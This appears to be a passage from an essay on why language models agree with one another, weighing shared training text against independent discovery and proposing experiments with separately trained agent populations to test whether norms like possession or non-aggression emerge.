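In theory, shared training text could explain all of the agreement between models. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (2025) points out that models which fitted the same body of text perfectly would agree on the probability of every string of words. Real models do not fit it perfectly, and developers train them further in different ways, but much of their agreement could still come from the shared text rather than independent discovery.

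Shared mistakes are good evidence of a shared source, since independent reasoners might all find a correct answer but are less likely to make the same errors. *The Digital Afterlife of Empires* (2026) asked four models about 300 writing systems and found their answers wrong in much the same directions.

Parikh traced the process in models whose developers had published versions from several stages of training. When asked to pick a word, a version of OLMo never produced "serendipity" in 199 attempts before it was trained on example answers, but did so in 27 of 198 attempts afterwards. In some of those examples, an imaginary random-word tool returned "serendipity" more often than any other word. For most categories, though, the earlier version already ranked the other models' most common answer above the alternatives, so the original training text and the later examples probably both contributed.

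Models may also get norms from their training. *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025) found that models' strategies in repeated games depended on the language of the prompt. Vietnamese prompts produced the most unconditional cooperation. With French prompts, the models tended to repeat a choice that had worked and change one that had not. This suggests that the models did not work out their strategies from the payoffs alone.

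Some agreement between models may be informative even though they learned from much of the same text. A strategy might appear in human writing because it is the best solution, and capable models might also work it out for themselves. But we cannot tell from agreement alone whether they worked it out or learned it from the text. Disagreements are easier to interpret. If models with so much shared training differ over whether to stop another agent's job, we should not expect minds with nothing in common to agree about it.

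### An experiment with agents trained apart

A better test would use populations of agents that had never encountered human language, recorded human behaviour or each other. Researchers could train 40 such populations from scratch in simulated worlds where water is scarce and fighting does harm. The populations should have different bodies, senses and ways of learning. Several teams should build the worlds without consulting one another, so that one programmer's idea of ownership does not end up in all of them.

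Holders and newcomers would have equal stakes in half of the worlds, and holders would have more to lose in the other half. Once each population had settled into habits, the researchers would stop all learning and pair agents from different populations, with no way to send messages. Only each pair's first meeting would count.

If chance alone decided between the possession rule and its reverse, each would win in about half of the populations that adopted either. If all 40 populations adopted one of the two, the probability that at least 30 would choose possession by chance is about one in 900, so that result would be good evidence that something in the problem favours possession. If the result appeared only where holders had more to lose, the difference in stakes would be the likely cause.

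Even then, strangers might not be able to rely on the rule. If 30 populations followed possession and 10 followed the reverse, two strangers from populations picked independently at random would follow the same rule only 62.5 per cent of the time. To exceed the 68 per cent needed in the earlier contest over a prize of 4, more than four-fifths of the populations would have to follow the same rule.

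The researchers should also vary population size, because a result from populations of 20 might not hold for populations of 20,000. *In Search of Machine Normativity* (2026) discusses experiments in which language models in a population repeatedly met in pairs and tried to choose the same word. Small populations could settle on either of two words. Above a certain size, populations that started in the same way always settled on the same word, even in some cases where the other word would have been just as stable. The threshold ranged from two agents to about ten thousand, depending on the model and the words.

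A test of non-aggression would include some worlds where a surprise attack destroys the other side and others where the victim survives and can retaliate. The researchers could then see whether populations that had learned to keep peace among their own members also spared strangers they would never meet again.

The record of AI agents trained without human data is not encouraging. Agents that learned the card game Hanabi by self-play did very badly with separately trained partners. A training method called other-play improved results considerably, but the same researchers had chosen that method for every agent.
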